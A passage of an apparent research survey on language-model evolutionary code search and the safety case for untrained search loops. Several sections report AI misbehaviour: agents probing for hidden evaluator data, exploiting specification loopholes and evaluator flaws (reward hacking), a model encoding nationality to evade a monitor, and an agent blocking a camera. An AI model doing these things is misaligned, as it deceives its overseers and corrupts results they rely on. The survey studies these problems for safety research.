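| Bin packing | GLM | 4.46% | 6.30% | 5.54% |
| Bin packing | Qwen | 3.70% | 5.98% | 6.13% |
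| Workshop | DeepSeek | 0.840 | 0.970 | 0.911 |
| Workshop | GLM | 0.847 | 0.928 | 0.931 |
| Workshop | Qwen | 0.820 | 0.981 | 0.978 |

The agent with experiments had the best average in every row. For comparison, Best Fit scores 6.55% on the same bin packing cases and FunSearch's published heuristic scores 6.10%.

When it could not run experiments, the agent did no better than OpenEvolve, and none of the six differences between them was statistically significant. On fresh test cases, OpenEvolve was significantly ahead in two of nine comparisons and the agent in none. OpenEvolve could submit twice as many candidates, but Peng and colleagues also found similar results after equal numbers of submissions. So being able to experiment improved the agent's results, but a continuing conversation, a memory of past attempts and the freedom to choose a starting program did not by themselves.

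With only five runs, the comparison could have missed a small benefit or harm from the conversation. A stronger model might make better use of a long memory, or it might need fewer experiments because it can predict what its code will do. The searches were also short, at 30 submissions per island, and a record of past attempts may be more useful after a thousand submissions.

The study also lacks a version in which the model could run experiments while working on one candidate but would carry over only what the outer loop stored. This version would test directly whether the agent needs a long horizon. If it matched the full agent, code could still control the sequence of steps, and each model call would become a short session with a fixed budget instead of a single request.

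#### Cost

A run cost $0.60 to $4.48 with experiments and $0.10 to $0.56 without them, which made the agent with experiments about 2.5 to 13 times as expensive. Peng and colleagues did not test whether the cheaper agent would have caught up by spending the same amount on extra submissions. At equal cost during the runs, the agent with experiments led on bin packing with all three models. In the workshop, the cheaper agent led early on because it made easy improvements while the other was still experimenting.

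The agent with experiments needed only 3 to 26 scored candidates to match the final quality of OpenEvolve, which produced up to 180. It also spent less in five of the six cases, all but GLM on bin packing, where it spent $0.96 to match a $0.69 OpenEvolve run. With DeepSeek, OpenEvolve generated 15,000 to 27,000 tokens per request, mostly reasoning, while the agent, which could run the code, generated about 1,000.

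Scoring fewer candidates would matter most where each score takes days. But the agent reduced the number by devising quick tests of its own, which was possible because it could generate realistic cases. This approach is not available to a researcher whose only informative test is to train a large model.

### Ten experiments on bin packing

In one run with GLM, an agent replaced Best Fit with a better rule in its first submission, after ten experiments.

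The agent began by generating 400 sequences of items and simulating Best Fit on them. Best Fit scored 6.46%, close to the official 6.55%, so the agent's test was a reasonable stand-in for the official one. In the simulation, 58% of the wasted space was in bins with fewer than 20 units left, too little for any item, since the smallest is 20 units.

The next five experiments tuned a table that scored each bin by the space left after adding the item. Two ran past the 60-second limit. The others cut the excess to about 6% but no further.

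In the seventh experiment the agent changed its approach. It estimated U(L), the amount of space that a bin with L units left will probably still be wasting at the end. Below 20 units, U(L) is simply L. Above 20 it is mostly between 7 and 11, however much room the bin has. An item of size *s* changes a bin's expected waste from U(L) to U(L − s), so the new rule chooses the bin with the largest value of

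U(L) − U(L − s).

Suppose an item of size 50 arrives and two bins have room for it, one with 65 units left and one with 90. Best Fit chooses the bin with 65 and leaves 15 units that no item can use. With the values in the submitted program, this choice raises the bin's expected waste from 9.5 to 11.1. Putting the item in the other bin lowers that bin's expected waste from 9 to 7, because the remaining 40 units can still take another item. The new rule therefore chooses the bin with 90.

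The first version of this rule had an excess of 6.10%, because the agent had no data on empty bins and had assumed they waste nothing. Two more rounds of tuning reduced the excess to 5.41% on the agent's own sequences and 5.64% on new ones. In the tenth experiment, the rule beat Best Fit on all four sets of 400 sequences. The official score was 5.39%.

Within a single step of the outer loop, the agent built a test, found where Best Fit wastes space, abandoned an approach that had stalled and checked the replacement on new data. A one-shot loop could have found the same rule by chance, but each failed attempt would have used up a scored candidate, and the scores alone would not have shown where the space was wasted. The agent's account of its work was less reliable, as comments in the submitted program wrongly attribute the values of U to "policy iteration," when the agent had adjusted them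 one at a time.

### Recovering equations

Peng and colleagues also ran both versions of the agent on twelve problems in which a program must recover the formula behind a set of data. Here the agent could examine the data itself. They compared these with LLM-SR, a one-shot evolutionary loop built for this task, and SR-Scientist, a single agent that can analyze data but has no population of programs. Each method ran once per problem.

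| Method | Formulas recovered, of 12 | Scored candidates | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with experiments | 11 | 316 | $6.54 |
| Agent without experiments | 6 | 3,988 | $12.12 |
| SR-Scientist | 6 | 83 | $6.59 |
| LLM-SR | 3 | 12,000 | $111.34 |

The counts include formulas with extra terms too small to matter. The full agent's final choice was exact for only six of the eleven problems, against five for the agent without experiments. However, the full agent had found an exact formula for all eleven during its search, and in the other five cases the final selection rule led to a different formula.

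One problem describes a population P that grows at the rate P(a + bP + c·sin ωt), where the constants are unknown. The evaluator fits constants automatically, but from its usual starting guess it settles on a wrong value of ω, so a correct formula scores very badly. The agents that could run experiments wrote a script that tried many values of ω, fitted the other constants for each and kept the best. Two of the three islands then had the exact formula in their first submission.

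The agent without experiments did the same scan through the evaluator, submitting one trial value of ω after another. It started the scan at its 54th submission and succeeded at its 107th. When scoring is quick and many submissions are allowed, an outer loop can therefore be used to run experiments, though slowly.

The equation results also weaken the case that conversation adds nothing, since the agent without experiments recovered twice as many formulas as LLM-SR with a third as many scored candidates. This evidence is suggestive at most, because the two systems differ in many other ways and the results of a single run per problem depend heavily on chance.

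### How much control to hand over

Other systems differ mainly in how many of the outer loop's decisions they give to the agent.

| System | What the agent decides | What stays outside the agent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | the content of one proposal | everything else |
| Vesper | how to develop one candidate over many steps | the evolutionary search around it |
| AgenticEvolve | what to test, which stored program to build on, when to submit | archive, exchange between islands, limits on submissions and experiments |
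| AVO | which earlier versions to study, what to change, when to measure | a rule for keeping versions, a supervisor for stalled searches |
| CORAL | what to look up, propose, evaluate and record | shared memory, hidden scoring |
| ReASearch, SimpleEvol | the course of the whole search | the scoring |

In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), Vesper packed 26 circles in a square better than OpenEvolve did with the same number of tokens, and also beat AlphaEvolve's record. It produced fewer candidates and spent more tokens on each. The advantage remained when the comparison used prices instead of tokens.

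In *AVO*, a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 the source code of existing attention kernels, hardware manuals and a benchmark, and let it work for seven days without human help. The agent tried more than 500 ideas and kept 40 versions, each of which had to produce correct output and be at least as fast as the best so far. The final kernel was up to 3.5% faster than NVIDIA's own library and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, the leading open alternative, though on some shorter inputs the difference was within measurement noise.

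The agent's progress came in jumps. Among the changes the team measured separately, the largest gain was 8.1%, on one type of attention. The kernel had been checking whether a rescaling step was necessary and skipping it when it wasn't, but the check made parts of the chip wait for one another. The agent removed the check, so the kernel now always rescales, using a factor of 1 when no rescaling is needed. Finding this kind of change requires measuring where the chip is idle, which a one-shot proposer can't do.

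On three other kernels, AVO did about 31% better than the strongest of three search loops, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, in the same amount of time. Their costs may have differed, so this result does not show which approach is more cost-effective.

*CORAL* (2026) reports that a single agent in control of its own search beat fixed evolutionary loops on mathematical, algorithmic and systems tasks. Four agents sharing a memory found solutions that one agent missed even with four times the compute. CORAL's agents often improved their programs after testing them locally, but Peng and colleagues point out that the system was not evaluated with local testing removed.

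In studies that removed an agent's tools for running code or analysing data, results usually got much worse. Peng and colleagues cite two examples besides their own. ReASearch, a single agent that decides what to evaluate, lost a third of its accuracy on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning test without its tool for running Python. Without data analysis, SR-Scientist solved 35.7% of its problems with one model, down from 63.6%, and lost less with two others. SimpleEvol also replaces the search controller with an agent, and gives it as little human guidance as possible, but it does not settle how much control is best either. Nobody has yet compared all these designs on the same tasks with the same model.

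In AgenticEvolve, agents read 242 of the 909 programs that other islands offered them. They made 215 submissions after reading another island's work. Of these, 169 improved the agent's own island, but only 29 improved the best result of the whole run, and 36 were identical copies of what the agent had read. The exchange evidently spread good programs between islands, but Peng and colleagues did not test whether it improved the final result by running the search without it.

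Giving an agent tools also gives it more ways to cheat. In an early AgenticEvolve run, a submitted program used a file path in an error message to find the evaluator's data. Peng and colleagues then cut most of the detail from the error messages, but agents in the final runs still tried to reach hidden data. An audit found no successful attempt, but the system relied on rules and later checks, not on a sandbox that would have blocked access. In the Vesper experiments, more capable models produced more such hacks, so the evaluator needs more protection as the proposer improves.

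### Two approaches to quantum circuits

Two projects from autumn 2026 applied these ideas to quantum computing. A quantum circuit is a sequence of operations, called gates, on quantum bits, or qubits. Useful circuits are too large for today's machines, so designers try to reduce both the number of qubits and the number of gates that take the most resources to run. These circuits are hard to score because an ordinary computer can't simulate most large ones.

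#### A loop with an independent evaluator

*Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026), from a Harvard and Anthropic project, describes an evolutionary search in which a model proposes circuits and a separate program checks and scores them. The model received plain-language specifications for eight circuits, according to Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026). According to a Chinese-language news report, *Claude提出新量子電路，如何省下計算過程的「草稿」？* (林, 2026), Claude Mythos 5 wrote Python programs that generate circuits and revised them after the evaluator returned errors and a score. The score was the number of qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive type of gate that flips one qubit depending on two others.

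The search on one task took about 53 hours. People wrote the initial instructions and occasionally asked Claude to explore more widely. A fixed evaluator judged every candidate, but Claude repeatedly revised its designs, so the project was not strictly a test of one-shot proposals.

In seven of the eight tasks, the new circuits used fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates than the best published ones. The eighth task was modular inversion, which means finding a number's reciprocal in arithmetic that wraps around. For example, the inverse of 3 modulo 7 is 5, because 3 × 5 = 15 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7.

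A quantum circuit cannot simply erase its intermediate results, so they occupy qubits until it undoes the calculations that produced them. Divsteps, a method for ordinary computers, makes a choice at every step, and recording all the choices would take too much space. The new circuit works out some of its earlier choices from the numbers it still holds, and records only those that would take a lot of computation to recover. This made divsteps practical for quantum circuits for the first time. The circuit is a new design rather than an existing one with better settings, though the underlying algorithm was already known.

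#### Teams of agents with proofs

Google DeepMind's project gave agents far more independence. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026) had teams of Gemini 4 agents write circuits and Lean proofs that each circuit is correct and uses the resources the agents claim. Proofs work for circuits with thousands of qubits, where testing is impossible.

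The teams shared proved results and notes on dead ends through a wiki. They also met at "conferences" to present unproved ideas and criticize one another's. Seven teams worked on one simulation from photochemistry, and the record passed from one team to another eight times after the first team's initial run. The largest single saving, 34%, began as one team's conference proposal, which another team refined and proved. A note that proved why a shortcut fails stopped two proposals from other teams. FunSearch's database, by contrast, discards failed programs.

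Averaged over three scientific simulations, 61% of the cost reduction after the teams began sharing work came from ideas within a team, 24% from conferences and 15% from shared wiki entries or proofs. These percentages are based on where each idea started. Shirobokov and colleagues do not report a run in which the teams worked separately, so it is unclear how much sharing helped.

#### Why the results cannot be ranked

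The DeepMind circuits needed up to 290 times fewer resources than the earlier ones, with the largest reduction in a routine that computes the arcsine function. The reductions for whole simulations were 11.8-fold for a problem in fusion research, 8.2-fold in photochemistry and 2.5-fold in drug metabolism. These numbers don't show whether teams of agents work better than a loop with an evaluator.

| | Harvard and Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
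|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Mythos 5 | Gemini 4 |
| Tasks | eight building blocks | search, arithmetic and three full simulations |
| Cost measure | Toffoli gates × qubits | T gates × qubits |
| Check | tests on sampled inputs, with a few failures allowed in some tasks | Lean proofs |

The cost measures count different gates, and the standards of correctness differ too. If a circuit is allowed to fail on a few rare inputs, the designer can sometimes leave out the parts that handle them. The DeepMind specification for photochemistry required a correct result for every input, including some that cannot occur in nature.

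The size of a gain also depends on the starting point. For the drug metabolism problem, the best published circuit had a cost of 2.26 trillion. Shirobokov and colleagues lowered this baseline to 1.09 trillion by applying other people's recent improvements and adjusting the estimate to their version of the task. Their own circuit has a cost of 0.437 trillion, so they report a 2.5-fold reduction. A less careful comparison with the published figure would have given 5.2-fold. The type of task matters too. Ordinary computers can simulate the arcsine circuits, so the agents could combine numerical tests with proofs. The full simulations need hundreds or thousands of qubits, so for those the agents had to rely on proofs.

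Neither project tried the other's method on its own tasks with the same model and budget. Other work from the same months is no easier to compare. *Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits* (2026) evolves circuits for physical qubits and checks how they withstand hardware errors, a step that, according to the paper, two related projects leave for later. In *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents* (2026), competing agents built on Claude submit solutions to evaluators that cannot change once the contest starts. Claude also wrote the code for those evaluators, which people wrote in most earlier loops, and the researchers validated each evaluator before any agent submitted a solution.

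People still set the limits of the search for both kinds of system. In the DeepMind project, agents found a loophole in how a specification counted Toffoli gates, and the specification had to change. The drug metabolism specification fixed the mathematical form of the problem, so the agents could rearrange the calculation but could not attempt the kind of reformulation behind several recent human advances.

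## Whether long-horizon training stays out of the system

A system with an untrained outer loop can still involve long-horizon training. The loop calls a model whose developer may have trained it on long tasks. Researchers can also train the model further while the search runs, or use the programs the search finds to train the next model. Even without any training, the loop can spread programs that cheat, one of the problems people hoped to avoid by leaving the search code untrained.

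### What the proposers learned beforehand

The proposers have become much stronger since 2023.

| Search | Proposer |
|---|---|
| FunSearch, 2023 | Codey |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro |
| ShinkaEvolve, 2025 | several models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini |
| Zarankiewicz numbers, 2026 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Magellan's compiler rules, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Gemini 3 Pro |
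| Harvard and Anthropic's quantum circuits, 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 |

FunSearch is probably the clearest case of a loop without long-horizon training, since Novikov and colleagues describe its models as relatively small and trained only on code. They describe the speed and quality of AlphaEvolve's two Gemini models but not their training. Earlier in 2025, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues wrote in *MONA* that developers were increasingly training language-model systems with multi-step reinforcement learning. They did not name particular models, but a frontier model from 2026 may well have learned from long tasks.

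Users have good reasons to choose the latest models. AlphaEvolve did worse in tests with only a small model, and *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* reports a similar limitation. Its search mixed Gemini 2.0 Flash with Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the first 100 rounds and later replaced Sonnet with the newer Opus 4.6, which made 60% of the proposals from the third phase on. In these runs, cheap models could design a good basic program, but getting close to the known upper limits took stronger ones. The paper did not test this in a controlled comparison. Each search cost only about $15 to $30, so there was little reason to avoid the stronger model.

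Weaker models are sometimes enough. Hill Sampling beat AlphaEvolve's circle-packing result with an open 20-billion-parameter model. But it relied on thousands of quick attempts, so the pressure to use the strongest proposer is probably greatest where each experiment takes a lot of time or compute.

A model can be stronger without having been trained on long tasks, because more data and computing power also improve models. But a user who picks the best available model gets whatever training its developer used, which may include long tasks.

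### Training on the search's own results

A frozen model starts every request with the same abilities, no matter how long the search has run. EvoTune, ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover use test-time training to improve the model during the search, and all three reward it for the score of a single proposal.

EvoTune alternates between a FunSearch-style search and training. It pairs higher-scoring programs with lower-scoring ones from the same prompt and trains the model to prefer the better program in each pair. *Algorithm Discovery With LLMs* (Surina, Mansouri and colleagues, 2025) tested it on bin packing, route planning and fitting blocks into a grid, using three small models and ten runs of each. The 50 best programs from EvoTune consistently scored higher than the 50 best from the same search without training. The comparison gave both methods the same number of programs, so it does not count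 the computation used for training. Raising the average score was easy, but getting a clear improvement in the best programs took careful tuning.

*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) trains the model after every batch of 512 programs. The reward is the evaluator's score for the new program, with penalties for replies that contain no edit, repeat an old program or produce code that fails. Training helped a weak model far more than a stronger one. On circle packing, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 2.35 after 200 batches with training and 2.10 after 600 batches without it. With a model of 8 billion parameters, the two averages differed by less than 0.0001.

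Wang and colleagues also froze the small model they had trained on circle packing and used it on other problems. It did better on average than the original model, so it had learned something general about improving programs. Training with a reward only for correctly formatted edits did not produce this gain.

#### TTT-Discover

A search needs one excellent program, and the average quality of its proposals hardly matters. TTT-Discover builds this into the training. It generates 64 programs from the same prompt and gives each one a weight

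w = exp(βR) / (the average of exp(βR) over the group),

where R is the program's reward and β sets how strongly the training favors the best. Suppose β is 2 and three programs have rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. Their weights are about 0.27, 0.73 and 2.00. Training makes programs with a weight above 1 more likely and the others less likely, so only the best program gets a boost. Ordinary reinforcement learning would compare each reward with the average of 0.5. The best and worst programs would then affect the model equally strongly, and the middle one would have no effect.

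In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) applied this to an open model with 120 billion parameters, at about $500 per problem. The method lowered the bound in Erdős's minimum overlap problem from AlphaEvolve's 0.380924 to 0.380876. Part of the gain may come from the model and the number of attempts, because 25,600 independent samples from the same model reached 0.380906. To separate the effects, Yuksekgonul and colleagues turned off parts of the method while optimizing a GPU kernel, keeping the number of proposals the same for each version.

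| Builds on earlier programs | Trains the model | Best running time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 5,352 |
| no | yes | 5,274 |
| yes | no | 2,061 |
| yes | yes | 1,203 |

The best human kernel took 1,371 microseconds, so in this test only the version with both parts beat it. Training alone achieved almost nothing. Wang and colleagues found the same in ThetaEvolve, where training that always started from the seed program did worse than a search with no training. In both systems, the long chain of improvements still accumulated in the program database.

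Yuksekgonul and colleagues point out that building on an old program effectively extends the horizon of an attempt. But the model gets no extra reward for a mediocre proposal if a later one turns it into a record-setting program. Only the search code credits a program for its offspring, by favoring starting points that have already led to good programs. These systems therefore add training without adding long-horizon rewards, though a single proposal can still include thousands of words of reasoning.

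#### Whether the training is worth it

Beck and colleagues tested a different kind of test-time training alongside Hill Sampling. In each round they made 64 slightly altered copies of the model's weights, scored the programs each copy wrote, and moved the weights toward the copies that did well. On circle packing this raised the average score but lowered the best one. Using the altered copies without moving the weights gave better results. This shows that training can improve typical proposals while losing rare, excellent ones, but it doesn't contradict the kernel result, because their training method differs from TTT-Discover's.

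Written notes may work as well as training. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes a system that turns search experience into lessons and strategies for a frozen model. The system beat test-time training in every setting tested, across two search frameworks, three models and five mathematical tasks. With one small model, it also needed about 83–85% less computation. If these results hold for other kinds of problem, developers would lose little by keeping the proposer frozen.

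*Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains only a small model, which proposes high-level changes, while the larger model that writes the solutions stays fixed.

### Programs that score well for the wrong reason

A search can reward cheating without changing any weights. Oved and colleagues found this when they checked the programs from their comparison of evolution and repeated sampling. On one task, a search system's best program skipped nearly all of the work, and the evaluator accepted the result. This made the system look about five times as good as sampling. When they counted only programs that did the whole task, the advantage fell to about 2%.

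Selection had made the problem worse. In the worst run, the 69 top-ranked programs all used the same exploit, and over a third of all candidates had the score it produced. The loop had shown the model such programs as good examples, so the model could produce more like them without having a long-term goal.

Three of the five evaluators accepted programs that left out most of the task. The other two, both for mathematical problems, checked the finished arrangement and did not have this weakness. Oved and colleagues recommend recording how much of the task each candidate completes, which would make such programs easy to find. Wang and colleagues found that several typos in a published AlphaEvolve evaluator had changed the problem being solved.

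A loop might also assemble an exploit over several individually harmless edits. This is unlikely if the loop keeps only improvements, because each edit would have to raise the score. Islands and MAP-Elites preserve some weaker programs, which makes such an exploit easier to assemble.

Exploiting the evaluator does more lasting damage if the model trains during the search, because training favors the highest-scoring programs. The skills ThetaEvolve's small model learned on circle packing carried over to other problems. A tendency to exploit evaluators might carry over too, although Wang and colleagues did not test this.

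### Search results as training data

A successful search produces thousands of scored programs, which a developer could use to train the next model. Novikov and colleagues called this a "natural next step" for AlphaEvolve and expected it to improve the next version of the system, but they did not report that Google had done it. Wang and colleagues similarly suggested training one model on many search problems at once.

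Other researchers reuse old programs without training on them. *TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) collected high-scoring programs from several tasks and started new searches from them, with a different group on each island.

Training on search results could bring back long-horizon rewards, depending on how the developer chooses the examples. Suppose a search reaches a record score through 15 edits. If the developer trains only on the edits that immediately raised the score, every reward still covers one step. Training on all 15 because the chain ended in a record would reward the early edits for a result that came much later. The two sets of examples could look almost identical, so an outsider might not be able to tell which one the developer used.

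### What a long-horizon reward changes

Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ran the most direct experiments on this question. They compared ordinary reinforcement learning with a method called MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval." Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase all the rewards that follow:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the current action, r₂ for the next one, and so on. The number γ, which is at most 1, can make later rewards count for less. MONA uses only r₁ + a₁, where a₁ is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this judgment without seeing what happens afterward. The model can still learn useful early steps, but only ones whose value the overseer can foresee.

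In the first experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Its reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, not on how thorough they were. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that its code could easily pass. Its reward rose, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. Given the same feedback, the model trained with MONA earned a lower reward but wrote better code.

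In the second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided each case from the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the rewritten text. It described the same finances more skeptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor did not detect this. The model trained with MONA did not learn to do this.

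The third setting was a simple grid game in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. The game ended when a camera detected this, but the agent could block the camera and score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the original team's data that the agent cheated in 91.5% of cases with ordinary reinforcement learning and in none with MONA.

#### Limits of the evidence

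All three settings are artificial, and the two with language models have only two steps. In the programming task, Farquhar and colleagues also told the model to act as a bad programmer, to leave room for training to improve it. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, partly because it prevents a model from learning good strategies that the overseer fails to recognize.

MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes a single step. In the programming task, a model could write code that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected answers. The exploits that Oved and colleagues found were of this kind, since one program could earn the false score without help from later ones. Search loops are therefore exposed to cheating that short-horizon rewards do not prevent.

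Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing the approval on outcomes. They let a frozen model finish the loan task and scored its decision. The cheating returned, because the model being trained learned to pass hints to the frozen one. A search that trains its proposer could therefore bring back multi-step cheating by rewarding each proposal for the best program that a frozen model later builds from it, even though each reward would go to a single proposal. EvoTune, ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover avoid this by using each program's own score.

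Heath also replaced the perfect overseer in the grid game with one that had learned from examples. The best run showed no cheating, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with the perfect overseer. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, while the original experiments used about a million, so the agent had probably not learned enough to do the task or to cheat. It is still unclear whether an imperfect overseer would prevent cheating after full training.

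### What survives of the safety case

The claim that the loop itself gives the model no reason to make long plans holds up well. It applies to frozen proposers and, as long as each reward covers only one proposal, to proposers that train during the search. The MONA experiments support the claim, though only in small settings.

The claim that people can read the plan and the memory also holds, whatever training the proposer has had. A one-shot proposer could pursue a scheme across several calls only by leaving traces in the programs or notes that the loop stores. People might miss those traces, just as the monitor in the loan experiment missed the hidden signal in readable summaries. A frozen proposer gets no reward during the search for hiding information this way, but it may have learned to do so beforehand.

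The claim that developers can do without long-horizon training is much weaker. FunSearch and the searches with small open models set records in mathematics without frontier models. But many of the more ambitious results used frontier models, and the published work on these searches does not rule out that those models had already been trained on long tasks. Where a model had such training, the search loop limits how the model can use it, but the developer has already taken the risks of the training itself.

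Evolutionary loops do not avoid reward hacking, because selecting candidates by score is enough to produce it. The evaluator therefore needs the same scrutiny whatever model proposes the candidates.

### An experiment that would settle more

A better test would start with two copies of an open model whose full training history is public. One copy would learn from tasks that end after a single reply, and the other from long projects in the same subjects, with one reward at the end. The researchers would then choose versions of the two copies that are equally good at single code edits, since otherwise a better result might only reflect better programming.

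Both copies would then serve as one-shot proposers in the same loop, with the same evaluators and the same number of tokens. The tasks should include some with slow, compute-heavy scoring and some where the initial approach eventually fails, since planning should matter most there. The researchers should also run both copies as persistent agents. If the copy trained on long projects did better only as an agent, developers could use the other copy in one-shot loops without losing performance.

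To measure cheating, the researchers could plant two flaws in each evaluator, one that a single edit can exploit and one that takes two edits in a row. A stricter hidden evaluator would reveal which programs had exploited them. If one copy exploited a flaw in 10% of runs and the other in 30%, the experiment would need about 60 runs of each copy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

A third copy could train on the same long projects but receive a separate reward for each step, as in MONA. This would show whether any differences come from practice on long tasks or from the long-horizon reward. If practice produces most of the gain in ability and the long-horizon reward causes most of the cheating, developers could train on long projects with much less risk by rewarding each step separately.

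Training would account for most of the cost, so outside researchers could probably afford the experiment only with small models. Their results might not hold for the largest models, which only the leading companies could test.
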